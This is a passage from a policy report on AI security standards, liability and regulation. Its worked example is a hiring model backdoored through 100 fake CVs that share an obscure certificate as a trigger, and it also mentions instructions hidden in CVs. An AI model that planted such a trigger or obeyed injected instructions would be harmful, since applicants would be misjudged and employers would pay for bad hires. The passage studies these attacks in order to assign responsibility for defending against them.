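In the United States, NIST is working on two sets of guidance. The first is a draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596). It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the area on securing components is directly about poisoned data and crafted inputs. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April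 and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page (SI stands for "super intelligence") still lists the draft as "Reviewing Comments".

The other project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to AI. NIST renamed these adaptations from COSAiS to COSIS in October. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page lists planned versions for five uses: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST has released a concept paper and an annotated outline of the version for predictive systems, but the page lists no full draft of any version.

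| Document | Status | Controls that an error-based framework lacks |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Draft, comments closed in July 2026 | Poisoning tests, stated assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-teaming |
| British code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Threat modelling, records of public data sources, hashes, a known good version to restore |
| NIST's cybersecurity profile | Draft under review | Security for each component of an AI system, within a framework that includes detection and recovery |
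| NIST's control overlays | Concept paper and one outline | Protection of training and test data, model weights and configuration settings |

A firm that needs a checklist now would do best to start with the British code or the ETSI standard, because they are finished and specify who should do each task. The NIST overlays may eventually be more useful to American organisations, many of which already use SP 800-53. The bank would gain from any of the four, because they cover attacks that SR 26-2 leaves out.

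### Who could have prevented the failure most cheaply

Several parties usually work on an AI product before anyone uses it. Suppose a university group publishes a free dataset of 20,000 CVs with scores. A stranger uses several accounts to add 100 high-scoring CVs that all mention the same obscure certificate. A developer fine-tunes a model on the dataset, an application builder turns the model into a hiring product, and 200 employers buy it. The stranger then sells the name of the certificate to job applicants.

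Assume that the attack would cost the employers €1 million in bad hires. The costs and probabilities in the table are also invented.

| Who acts | Precaution | Cost | Chance of stopping the attack | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset publisher | Verify contributors and limit how much each can add | €5,000 | 60% | €600,000 |
| Model developer | Audit the contributors and test the model with rare phrases | €60,000 | 50% | €500,000 |
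| Application builder | Give the model only checked facts, such as degrees and years of work | €40,000 | 80% | €800,000 |
| 200 employers | Verify the claims of shortlisted candidates | €400,000 | 70% | €700,000 |

The publisher's precaution is by far the cheapest, but the builder's is still worth adding. If the two precautions work independently, the publisher's reduces the expected loss to €400,000 and the builder's reduces it further to €80,000. After that, an audit by the developer would cost €60,000 and save €40,000, while the employers' checks would cost €400,000 and save €56,000. Employers may have other reasons to check candidates, but it makes little sense for 200 of them to pay for a problem that the publisher and the builder could have mostly solved.

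Who is responsible depends on the attack. If a candidate hides instructions in a CV, the dataset publisher can't prevent the attack, but the builder can by keeping the hidden text from reaching the model. In the invoice case, the builder can enforce payment limits in software, but only the firm can decide who may edit its supplier database.

The publisher also has little reason to spend the €5,000, since it gives the dataset away and loses nothing when an employer hires the wrong person. If it were liable for €1 million, it would probably stop offering the dataset for free. It would be better to put pressure on the developer, which profits from the data and can refuse datasets without records of who contributed what. Publishers would then have to keep these records if they wanted developers to use their datasets, and developers could help pay for the record-keeping.

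### Who is liable now

Once the high-risk rules apply, regulators will hold the application builder responsible under Article 15, because it is the provider of the hiring product. The builder cannot excuse itself by showing that the poisoned data came from someone else. Employers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions, monitoring the system and suspending its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

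The builder needs information from its suppliers to meet its own duty. The Act requires a written agreement in which the model developer commits to provide the necessary information and technical access, and the July amendment made breaches of this requirement subject to fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The dataset publisher would probably be exempt, so the organisation that could take the cheapest precaution would have no duty to do so.

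An employer can also become the provider by accident. If it uses a general chatbot to score job applicants, it changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate and share documentation, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Employers should check the terms for that restriction before using a chatbot this way.

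Fines go to public authorities and do not compensate victims. The most important change for compensation is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for certain harm caused by a defect, even without proof of negligence. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable. The fact that an attacker exploited the defect does not reduce a manufacturer's liability.

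This would help a patient injured by a poisoned medical system, but not most of the victims described so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with property and data for professional use largely excluded. The rejected job applicant lost an opportunity, which is not on that list, and the firm that lost €18,400 to the invoice attack is not an individual. The applicant might have a claim under discrimination or data protection law. The firm would have to rely mainly on its contract with the assistant's supplier, and that contract may cap damages at a year's fees or exclude losses from attacks. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but it later withdrew the proposal.

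The attacker is also liable in theory, but victims may never identify the person who posted 100 fake CVs, and that person may live in a country that will not cooperate.

### Binding rules or flexible guidance

The case for binding rules is that the market rewards security poorly. Buyers can see whether a hiring product is fast and accurate, but not whether its maker checked who wrote the training data. A developer that skips this check can therefore undercut one that pays for it. Voluntary guidance doesn't change this, because the companies most likely to follow it are those that already take security seriously. Guidance can also take as long to produce as law. NIST began its control overlays in 2025 and had not completed a draft more than a year later.

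On the other side, attacks change faster than legislators can respond. If a law had capped the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test at 3% within 15 attempts, Claude Opus 5 would have passed in July 2026 (2.0%) and failed in September (4.8%), when the test included new attacks. With a fixed test, developers also know exactly what to train for. And complying with rules costs money, which large AI companies can afford more easily than small ones. The US government has put particular weight on cost. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order instead calls for a voluntary framework under which companies disclose their models, and for prosecutors to prioritise crimes committed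 with AI.

These arguments apply to different kinds of rule. A pass mark or a required filter can go out of date within months, but a duty to record data sources, name a responsible person or disclose how testers attacked a product will still make sense when attacks change. Legislators could make those duties binding and leave the choice of defences to guidance that experts update every few months. The AI Act partly follows this approach, with broad duties in the law and methods in the standards, but its delay shows the weakness of postponing the duties until the methods are ready.

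Reporting is the clearest candidate for a binding rule. A company that finds poisoned data in a public dataset gains little by announcing it and may lose customers, while every other user of that dataset would benefit from knowing. A legal duty to report discovered poisoning, even if it has caused no harm, would cover backdoors that nobody has used yet, which the AI Act's definition of a serious incident probably misses. Legislators could keep the number of reports manageable by limiting the duty to data or models that other organisations also use, and could let companies report confidentially until a fix is available.
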